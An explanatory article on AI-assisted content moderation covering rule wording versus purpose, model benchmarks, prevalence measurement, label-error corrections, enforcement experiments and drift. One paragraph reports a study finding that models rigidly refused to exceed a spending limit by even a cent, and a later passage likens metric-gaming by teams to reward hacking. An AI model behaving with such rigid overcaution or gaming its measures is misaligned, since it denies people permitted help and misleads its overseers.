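A clear rule can also fail its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used examples such as a restaurant that bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb its customers. As worded, the rule excludes a blind man's well-trained guide dog but allows a naughty pet monkey, though only the monkey goes against the rule's purpose. The researchers gave such cases to 115 people and several LLMs. Wording and purpose both affected the people's and the models' judgments, and the models generally gave wording more weight. This held for new examples that the models could not have seen in training.

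An LLM that audits decisions is therefore unlikely to apply the text purely literally, even if instructed to. Models also differ in how they balance wording and purpose. This table gives the share of cases in which two models, both since replaced, found that someone had broken the rule. The ranges cover two versions of the instructions.

| Model | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose broken |
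|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 89–98% | 18–24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54–70% | 46–49% |

When a post broke only the wording of a rule, an audit by Claude 3 Opus would nearly always have rated its removal as defensible, while an audit by Gemini 1.5 Pro would often have rated it as a mistake. A platform should therefore test its auditor on cases like the guide dog before relying on it.

Models may be stricter when they have to act on a rule themselves. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that models of the time almost always refused to exceed a limit, even when flour cost one cent more than a friend had said to spend. People were much more willing to make an exception, especially for small amounts.

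Meta can make a "spirit of the policy" allowance when a written rule conflicts with its purpose. In Sri Lanka, the written rule prohibited a medical trade union's appeal for donated medicines, but the rule's stated purpose was to encourage safety, and hospitals were running out of drugs. Meta's internal teams issued an allowance for all such posts in the country, and ordinary reviewers applied it from 27 April to 10 November 2022. An audit against the written rule alone would have classed each of those approvals as indefensible, yet the Oversight Board found that the allowance was right. Some of the decisions that Reddit's auditor labeled "accurate but indefensible" could also be justified exceptions, rather than mistakes that the model and the moderator shared.

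The video of the 14-year-old bride is the reverse case. It had about 10.9 million views, and 203 users reported it, but several reviewers found no violation. Their internal guidance defined facilitating exploitation narrowly, as transporting, transferring or harbouring victims, which does not cover a make-up session. According to the Oversight Board's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*, Meta later removed the video but did not give the user a strike, a penalty on the account, because it had relied on the policy's purpose rather than its wording. The Board thought that facilitation should include any material help, such as a beautician's services. An audit would probably have found the reviewers' decisions defensible under the internal guidance but not under the Board's definition. A defensibility score therefore means little unless the platform states which text the auditor used.

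### Whether unwritten norms are expertise or bias

On Reddit, volunteers make most of these judgements, often without writing down why. O'Herlihy and Català divide the 5,449 defensible disagreements in their balanced sample into two kinds. In some, the rules allowed both decisions. In others, the model followed the written rules while the moderator applied an unwritten norm. They don't publish how many were of each kind, though the split matters more than the total, because the model made no error in the first kind but may have failed to serve the rule's purpose in the second.

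There is a good case that unwritten norms carry a policy's intent. O'Herlihy and Català regard vague rules as a deliberate choice, because very specific rules create loopholes and general ones let moderators handle unforeseen situations. Vague rules therefore depend on moderators' judgement. Neumann and colleagues add that the same word can mean different things in different communities, and that a policy in a prompt has to include all the nuance that people used to supply at several stages. On this view, a model that follows only the text applies an incomplete version of the rule.

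The opposing argument is that unwritten norms are often just inconsistency or prejudice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined how people choose between AI systems' answers under a set of principles. People often chose a different answer from the one that all the relevant principles supported, so they were not merely filling gaps in the rules. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, in order to reduce subjectivity, bias and unequal enforcement. The effect of dialect on labellers in Sap and colleagues' experiment supports this concern.

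Official exceptions can be unfair too if they stay unwritten. Meta said its Sri Lankan allowance might also cover posts in Sinhala from outside the country, but it did not mention Tamil, the other official language, spoken mainly by Tamil and Muslim minorities. People who reported the posts could not have known the exception existed. The Oversight Board accepted this exception but objected to secret ones in general. It recommended that Meta consider a written exception whenever it repeatedly uses the allowance for the same purpose.

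Reddit's public moderation logs contain evidence for both views. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions over five years in 24 communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case where moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions. In most of these cases, a person reversed a bot's decision, typically by restoring a comment that a keyword filter had removed. When one person reversed another's decision, the person who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. This is consistent with moderators learning from experience, although seniority may also just give people the confidence to overrule others.

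Alipour and colleagues then gave six LLMs each community's description and rules along with a comment, and compared their answers with the final decision. On cases that people had disputed among themselves, the best model, Llama 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. It reached only 0.61 on cases that people had decided without a dispute. Something other than the rules and the comment must have influenced many decisions. Local norms are one possibility. Another is that almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review, so the decision may have had little to do with the comment itself. If so, a model trained to predict these decisions from the comment alone would lack the information that explains them.

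A platform can judge unwritten norms one at a time. It can collect cases where the model followed the policy's text and the moderator did not, and ask policy experts which decision better serves the rule's purpose, without telling them who made which. If the experts regularly side with the moderators for a reason they can state, the platform can add that reason to the policy. The platform can also change details of a post that shouldn't matter, such as the author's dialect, and see whether the moderators' decisions change. If they do, the norm behind those decisions should not become training data, no matter how many moderators share it.

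### Cases that need more facts

Sometimes a policy's text and purpose can't settle a case because a necessary fact is missing. For example, a graphic photograph of an injury may be acceptable in a first aid course but not in a post meant to shock. If nothing in the post shows which it is, a better-written rule won't help. Reddit's ambiguity index does not separate these cases from those caused by vague rules, so missing facts may explain some of the 7.4% of r/AskReddit decisions that stayed ambiguous under the full rules.

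*RuleSafe-VL*, published in May 2026, tests whether models detect when facts needed for a moderation decision are missing. It uses rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. In 1,248 of its 2,166 image-text pairs, the decision depends on an unstated audience or purpose. The developers removed cases where the policy text itself supported incompatible readings, so the test covers missing facts and not open texture.

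Each model had to classify cases as decidable or not. The table shows the macro F1 and the range of recall for each kind of case across the three policy areas.

| Labeller | Macro F1 | Recall, decidable cases | Recall, undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 39–62% | 72–82% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.1 | 17–47% | 88–94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 | 76–79% | 33–54% |
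| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 78–83% | 14–34% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 | 90–92% | 4–13% |

Gemini 3.1 classified nearly every case as decidable, while InternVL3.5-8B classified most decidable cases as needing more context. The small Qwen model did best because it was the most balanced, not because it was generally more capable. Splitting the policy into individual rules and showing how they fit together raised Claude's score by about 3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by about 4, so stating the rules more clearly did not reliably help. Newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini have since been released.

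Supplying the missing fact did not solve the problem either. The developers gave each model several versions of each undecided case, with different audiences and purposes, and counted how often it got every version right. The experts did so in 84.2% of cases and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in 35.4%. Some models leaned towards removal. InternVL3.5-8B was right 99.5% of the time when the added context made the post a violation, but only 22.4% of the time when the context made it acceptable. A platform that relied on such a model would remove most of the medical and educational posts that its exceptions allow, even after telling the model what the posts were for.

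## Measuring how much violating content users see

The tests described so far measure the quality of decisions, not how much violating content people see. They count each post once, so a missed video with ten viewers matters as much as one with ten million.

Platforms often measure violating content by how much they remove. Google, for example, reports removing more than 20.7 million YouTube videos in the second half of 2025. This number would rise if YouTube got better at finding violations, but also if people uploaded more of them, the rules became stricter, or the system made more mistakes. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but its estimate of their share of daily users also rose, from 4% to 5%.

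Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also gives a proactive rate, which is the share of violating content Meta found before anyone reported it, out of all the violating content it acted on. If Meta acted on 100 posts and found 95 of them before anyone reported them, the rate is 95%, no matter how many other violating posts it missed.

User reports have different gaps. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and don't report violating content they sought out. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of reports that reviewers confirm. Many reports are also mistaken, including most of those in Google's queue.

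Prevalence avoids these problems by starting from what people saw:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ views of all content

Suppose users view content 10 million times in a day. Nine violating posts get 10 views each, and a tenth gets 50,000. Violating posts therefore account for 50,090 of the 10,000,000 views, a prevalence of 0.50%. If the platform had blocked the nine obscure posts before anyone saw them, it could say that it stopped 90% of violating posts, but prevalence would still be 0.50%. Blocking only the popular post would have cut prevalence to 0.0009%.

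### Pinterest's daily estimate

Measuring prevalence requires labeling many items because random samples contain few violations. If prevalence is 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 views will include about ten violating ones, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes a network where prevalence was so low that reviewers found no violations on many days, so the network reported the upper end of the interval instead. This is cautious, but an upper bound can fall just because the platform labels more items.

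Pinterest's system, which Dobi and colleagues described in 2026, looks for violations where they are most likely to be:

1. Every item that users saw that day gets a weight, which is its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection.
2. Software draws a fixed number of items, with heavier items more likely to be drawn.
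3. An LLM labels each item using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed.
4. The calculation divides each item's views by its probability of selection, which cancels out the extra attention to risky content.

Because the selection probability is proportional to views times score, the last step makes each item count for about 1 divided by its score. Suppose a day's sample looks like this:

| Risk score | Items sampled | Violating items | Each item counts for |
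|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 1 | 20 |

The raw share of violating items is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. The reweighted estimate is (20 × 2 + 1 × 20) ÷ (100 × 2 + 900 × 20), or 0.33%. If the safety models get worse at spotting violations, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation, severely degrading the models' scores made the confidence interval 63% wider and shifted the average estimate by less than 0.3%.

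The example also shows that a single low-scoring violation can strongly affect the estimate. It supplies a third of the numerator, and without it the estimate would fall to 0.22%. Relying more heavily on the score makes this weakness worse. In the simulation, sampling with the unmodified score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the unmodified score.

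On the live platform, the risk score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three unnamed policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest says it can typically detect relative changes of 5.0% to 6.5% in an area's prevalence by comparing weekly averages. If prevalence were 0.1%, a 6% rise would take it to 0.106%. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for detectable changes as a best case because it assumes each day's error is independent. They also say day-to-day movements often come more from labelling decisions and changes in what people post than from sampling.

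Before Pinterest adopts a measure, it compares the LLM's labels with experts' labels on a reference set. It also compares the resulting prevalence with an estimate based on majority votes of three human reviewers. Once the measure is in use, people recheck a random part of the daily sample. The safety models help choose the sample but never supply labels, so the estimate can include violations that those models missed. It will still miss a violation if the LLM misapplies the policy.

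### When false alarms outnumber violations

The confidence interval covers luck in the sampling but not mistakes in the labels. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, and the LLM has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of just 0.1%. In a million views, it would produce these results:

| | Views | Labelled violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating content | 1,000 | 900 |
| Permitted content | 999,000 | 999 |
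| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,899 |

Measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure of 0.10%, and more than half of the apparent violations are false alarms. The measure also understates real improvements. If the platform halved true prevalence to 0.05%, measured prevalence would fall by only 24%, to 0.145%.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. Gemini 3.5's rate on random Bluesky posts was about 1.5%, which would turn a true prevalence of 0.1% into a measured 1.6%. That test covered all of Bluesky's rules at once. A prompt for a single policy should have a lower rate, but the rate would have to be about 15 times lower to reach 0.1%.

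If the platform knows the error rates, it can work backwards. Measured prevalence is the violations that the labeller catches plus its false alarms:

measured = recall × true + false positive rate × (1 − true)

Solving for the true figure gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true = (measured − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

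In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which matches the true prevalence. But the platform has to estimate the error rates too. Suppose experts check 10,000 permitted items and find that the LLM wrongly flagged ten. The best estimate of the false positive rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
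|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 0.18% | 0.01% |
| 0.20% | −0.01% |

The corrected figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.16%. The method is known to sometimes produce impossible negative results, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. Similarly, an early COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, produced an unweighted estimate that 1.2% of people had antibodies, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, but one reanalysis produced a range of 0% to 2.1% (*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*).

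Experts would have to check about 380,000 permitted items to narrow the estimated false positive rate to between 0.09% and 0.11%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts with the prevalence that experts find in a small random sample. It then adjusts this figure according to how much more or less often the LLM flags items in the full sample than in the small one. With 10,000 expert labels, it would put prevalence in this example between about 0.05% and 0.15%, which is better but still wide.

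Having experts recheck everything the LLM flags takes less work. In the example, they would make 1,899 checks and find the 900 real violations, and dividing by the recall of 90% gives the correct total of 1,000. The platform still needs to know the recall, but an error in it distorts the estimate less. If recall were really 80%, the true total would be 1,125, so the estimate would be 11% too low.

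Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. If prevalence suddenly rises, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the apparent violations that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change. Experts usually find the false alarms to be borderline content rather than harmless posts, so a rise may still reflect something users would notice.

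### What the published figures show

YouTube calls its measure of prevalence the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate is based on reviewers' decisions on a sample of views and excludes spam. YouTube (2021) reported a rate of 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

More recent figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

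| Type of content | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes are only 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points, and a similar change in the labellers' false positive rate would shift the measured figures by about as much.

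Changes in labelling have affected Meta's figures before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in several categories largely to changes in reviewer training and review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Instagram's nudity figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% the following quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason. That March report also says that Meta's next figures would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The fall in nudity on Facebook appeared in those figures, so some of it could come from the change of labeller. Relabelling an old sample with the new method would show how much.

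Changing the rules also changes prevalence. YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says this slightly raised the Violative View Rate. Relaxing a rule lowers prevalence, even if people see the same posts.

### Who sees it, and how bad it is

Users can have very different experiences even when the average share of views that are of violating content is the same, such as 0.1%. Suppose everyone views 200 items a day. If violations are spread evenly, about 18% of users will see at least one in a day and about 75% in a week. If 1% of users get all the violations, they will see an average of 20 a day and everyone else will see none. Dobi and colleagues propose also measuring user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation, but leave the details to future work.

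This arithmetic helps explain a dispute in New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta, because a large share of teenagers can see bullying even if it accounts for well under 1% of views. Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* describes testimony about a 2021 survey of nearly 238,000 users, in which about a third of those aged 13 to 15 had witnessed bullying and one in ten had experienced it. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility. Swift's (2026) *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* reports that a Meta vice president also disputed testimony that internal research showed a high prevalence of bullying. The survey and the prevalence figures also measure different things, because teenagers decide for themselves what counts as bullying, while reviewers apply Meta's definition.

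In August 2026, the judge ruled that Meta's prevalence reports were insufficient to inform the public about the risks to young users. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an expert who testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems". This criticism fits the labels, which depend on what Meta's definitions cover and what its reviewers recognise, somewhat better than it fits the sampling of views, which can include violations that enforcement missed. A prevalence figure for all users also gives little information about what teenagers see.

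Prevalence also ignores severity. A gory photograph that a million people scroll past counts a million times as much as a death threat that only its target sees. A platform could give serious violations more weight, but it would have to decide how many views of a gory photograph are as bad as one threat.

The people a post harms may not be the people who view it most. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. The group found that violent threats rose sharply from the six months before Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025 to the six months after. The analysis had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of a tense political year. But even a large rise in threats against 100 people would barely change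 a figure based on everything Facebook users see.

Finally, prevalence measures violations of the written policy, even where that policy fails its purpose. The child-marriage video's 10.9 million views would have counted as views of permitted content under Meta's internal guidance, and the Sri Lankan appeals for medicine would have counted as violations on a strict reading of the policy.

### Counting wrongful removals

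A platform can lower prevalence by removing more permitted posts along with the violating ones, because nobody can view a removed post. It therefore needs a separate measure of wrongful removals. Counting successful appeals is a poor way to measure them, since many people never appeal.

A random audit of removed posts is better, and it can be small because mistakes are common among them. If experts check 1,000 removals and find 90 mistakes, the error rate is 9%, give or take about 2 points. Finding missed violations requires a much larger sample of the posts that the platform left up, which is why Pinterest needs such an elaborate system. The experts could also record whether each removal served the rule's purpose. This would reveal removals that the policy requires but that the people who wrote it would regret.

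In late 2025, Meta began to publish its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and averaged about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much lower than one in ten because it is a share of all content, not of removals, and people had produced hundreds of billions of items. If the total was 200 billion and Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of it, that would be 100 million mistakes in three months.

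An average can also hide a short failure. Meta says a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during a "very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025, when its rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

Wrongful removals and prevalence are most informative when considered together. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. One exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

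Neither figure counts posts that people decided not to write. User surveys can cover those, as well as harmful content that the rules allow. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025) describes a survey of around 7,000 people that found a rise in harmful content after Meta's changes. People surveyed only after a change have to compare the platform with their memory of it, and news coverage may influence their answers. Asking the same questions before and after the change would be more reliable.

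### Experiments on enforcement

A platform can apply enforcement to some users and not others to find out whether it changes anything beyond what people see. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported and a model rated likely to be removed. This reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people saw the comments before anyone reported them. The second trial began in November 2023 and used Google's Perspective classifier to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. In both trials, the researchers found no significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or posted,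 or how much offensive content they wrote. Apart from the intended drop in views, the only effect was that the comments people saw in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average.

Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out weak filtering as the explanation. The percentage reductions support this, but the absolute numbers are less convincing. After the second trial began, the average member of the unfiltered group saw 0.085 offensive posts and 0.237 offensive comments, compared with 0.004 and 0.071 in the filtered group. That is about 0.25 fewer offensive items per person over 60 days. The first filter reduced exposure by about 0.3 comments per person over 30 days, although the two trials defined "offensive" differently. Most people would hardly notice either change. The trials are good evidence that this kind of filtering does not drive users away, but weaker evidence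 about what would happen on a platform where people see a lot of abuse. They also did not measure how people felt.

Randomising the removal of serious violations is harder to justify, because it means deliberately leaving harmful posts up for some people. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided this by using Facebook's existing thresholds. Its classifier for violence and incitement hid comments above one score and deleted those above a higher score. Comments just above and just below a threshold should be much alike, so a sudden difference in what happens afterwards is probably an effect of the enforcement. Other systems also delete some comments below the threshold and spare some above it, so the researchers adjusted for this:

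effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour ÷ jump in the probability of deletion

They applied this to 412 million comments from the summer of 2022 by 1.3 million US users. Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for similar people just below the threshold. In threads with no more than 20 comments at the time, deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by other participants. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's behaviour.

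The difference is likely because Facebook warns people when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them. Grüning and Katsaros suggest the same about Nextdoor's silent filters. A trial that hid the same comments with and without a notice would test this explanation directly.

The Facebook study counts a violation only when the system acts on a comment, so people who learned to word their threats differently would appear to have improved. After a deletion, first-time offenders also wrote 4.6 fewer comments over the next week, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold, though the drop was no longer significant after three weeks. If the deleted comment was sarcasm like the South Carolina caption, the warning would have discouraged someone who had done nothing wrong.

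An experiment on one platform can also miss what people do elsewhere. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied 8 million users of a video app in India, some of whom got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but their use of the app fell by 35%. If both figures count views, prevalence, or the toxic share of what they watched, would have risen slightly even though exposure fell. In a survey, the most affected users said they had switched to other apps, where the experiment could not measure what they saw.

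## How systems drift away from the policy

When a platform's prevalence figure changes, or more appeals start to succeed, the platform has to find out whether people are posting different things or its own system has changed. Drift away from the policy has several causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, retraining on recent labels helps if language has changed, but does harm if the reviewers who produced those labels have started to misread a rule.

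### Old labels under a new policy

A policy can change overnight, but the labels a model has already learned from still reflect the old one. In *Case as Judge*, a fine-tuned model's average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6% after a policy change altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts. A model that ignored the change would score about the same. It would still be right on roughly 76.6% of the four fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, which contributes about 61 points. On the other fifth, it could be right only where its old answer had been wrong, which adds at most 5 points.

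Outdated labels also affect a model that uses them only as examples. A general model that looked up similar cases with their old labels lost 11 points of average precision after the change, while the same model without any cases lost 4. Precision was still higher with the old cases (54%) than without them (46%).

Giving a model a new policy doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 images, nearly all of which were acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy bans. Alongside F1, the paper reports a paired score, in which a model gets credit only if it correctly changes its decision when the policy for the same image changes.

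| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The small Qwen model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 even though it hardly ever responded to a change of policy. Its accuracy was only 51%, but it achieved a respectable F1 by flagging most images. PolicyShiftGuard-7B probably did best because its training, like CoPE's, included policies that require opposite decisions on the same item. On policies left out of its training, its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78%. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini have replaced the ones in this test.

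### New words and new targets

Content can change while the policy stays the same. "Gammon" means ham, but in Britain it has also become a political insult. Some people change their wording to get past a classifier, which speeds up this drift.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o, since replaced, had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. This fall overstates how much worse it did on the newer posts, because F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are. Estimates based on the scores of a small model that flagged almost nothing suggest that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only 29% of the 2022 posts. With those proportions, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while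 its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The change in proportions alone would account for roughly four fifths of the fall in F1.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that new words affect how models label text. It replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks were also not useful for predicting which models did best on the dated posts.

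A change in a small part of the traffic may barely affect an overall measure. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a small classifier on older online comments and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text was 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the toxic comments that the model missed had risen from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. The lack of an alarm is less surprising than it seems, because the researchers set the alarm level very high. Even a different collection, written to fool classifiers, reached only 0.28. The more sensitive measures relied on human labels, which a platform gets late, if at all.

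Xin and colleagues then updated the model with 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the model was likely to get them wrong. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. The study reports a recall of 85.0% after an update with 800 random examples, but it also reports that the toxic comments missed after that update made up 5.0% of all test comments. The other results imply that half the test comments were toxic, so the 5.0% figure would mean a recall of 90%. Because these figures conflict, the study doesn't show which examples work best.

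These declines are modest. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports a much faster decline on a related task, predicting which Stack Exchange questions would attract engagement. The classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining the classifier every quarter kept its performance much steadier. Popular topics probably change faster than threats or nudity do, so a platform should measure its own rate of decay before choosing a retraining schedule.

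### Changes in reviewers, models and targets

Reviewers' accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false positive rate rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people in an image-labelling task passed the attention checks but were over 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session. It proposes a system that tracks each person's recent accuracy and sends them fewer items when it falls, but the hate speech test of this system used simulated reviewers.

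Tiredness wears off, but a new habit, such as treating every insult as harassment, can spread through a whole team and persist without lowering the team's kappa. Changes in training can also shift a whole team's labels, as they did at Meta.

If a platform rents an LLM, the supplier may also replace the model. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5 had higher recall and a lower false positive rate than GPT-4.1, but switching would still change removals and measured prevalence even if the policy and the posts stayed the same. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have raised both recall and the false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore use a fixed version of the model where the supplier allows it, and test every update on the reference set before using it. They also store the model, prompt and policy versions with each day's labels, which makes a sudden change easier to trace.

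A team can also cause drift by improving the number it is judged by, much as a model does in reward hacking. Suppose true prevalence is 0.10%, and the LLM that measures it catches 90% of violations. If the team uses the same LLM to remove posts before anyone sees them, measured prevalence will fall to zero, because the LLM will have removed every post it would count. True prevalence will still be about 0.01%. The platform will also have wrongly removed the permitted posts that the LLM used to count by mistake, and measured prevalence won't reflect those errors.

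Pinterest faces this risk because it uses prevalence as a goal for its teams. It keeps the LLM that measures prevalence separate from the models that enforce the rules, and the LLM's labels never lead to a removal. This separation gives only partial protection, because the LLM and the enforcement models may miss the same violations.

### Violations that nobody reviews

Drift can also come from the way a platform collects its labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

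In moderation, the problem arises when reviewers see only the posts a model flags. Violations the model misses never get a label, so the next model can't learn from them. Suppose users post 1,000 open threats and 1,000 veiled ones every month. The model flags 90% of the open threats and 10% of the veiled ones, and reviewers label every flagged post correctly. The platform then trains a new model on those labels. Nine in ten of the threats in its training data are open, so the new model might catch 95% of open threats and 5% of veiled ones.

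| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Open threats flagged and labelled | 900 | 950 |
| Veiled threats flagged and labelled | 100 | 50 |
| Veiled share of real threats | 50% | 50% |
| Veiled share of labelled threats | 10% | 5% |
| Measured recall | 82% | 90.5% |
| True recall | 50% | 50% |

The test set used to measure recall has the same mix of threats as the labels. In the first round, 90% of the test threats are open and 10% are veiled. The model catches 90% of the open threats and 10% of the veiled ones, so measured recall is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. In the second round it is 90.5%, so the platform would think its model had improved even though it still misses half of all threats. If the platform tested the model only on posts that the same model had flagged, measured recall would be 100% by definition.

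The damage is greater if the platform uses unflagged posts as examples of permitted content. In the first round, 900 of the 1,000 veiled threats would then be labelled as permitted, and a model that learned to recognise veiled threats would learn to score them at about 0.1. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows in a toy example how far such a loop can go. The model observes outcomes only for the cases it accepts, and those all turn out well, so retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting allowed.

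A platform is in a better position than a court because it can review any post. Suppose it receives a million posts a month and also reviews a random 1% of the unflagged ones, or about 10,000. In the first round, the model missed 100 open threats and 900 veiled ones, so the sample should contain about one open threat and nine veiled ones. The platform counts each of these as 100 threats, because it sampled one in 100 unflagged posts. Adding the flagged threats gives an estimate of 1,000 threats of each kind and an overall recall of 50%.

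With only ten missed threats in the sample, the estimate of recall could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, but even that range is enough to show that 82% is wrong. Giving each of the ten a weight of 100 would also restore the right mix in the training data. Nine examples are too few to teach a model much about veiled threats, but experts can use them to search for similar posts to label. Sampling risky posts more heavily, as Pinterest does to measure prevalence, would find more violations for the same money.

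Every post must have some chance of being selected for human review. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when human decisions determine which cases get labels. For example, reweighting can't correct for a kind of veiled threat that reviewers never see, because the sample has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

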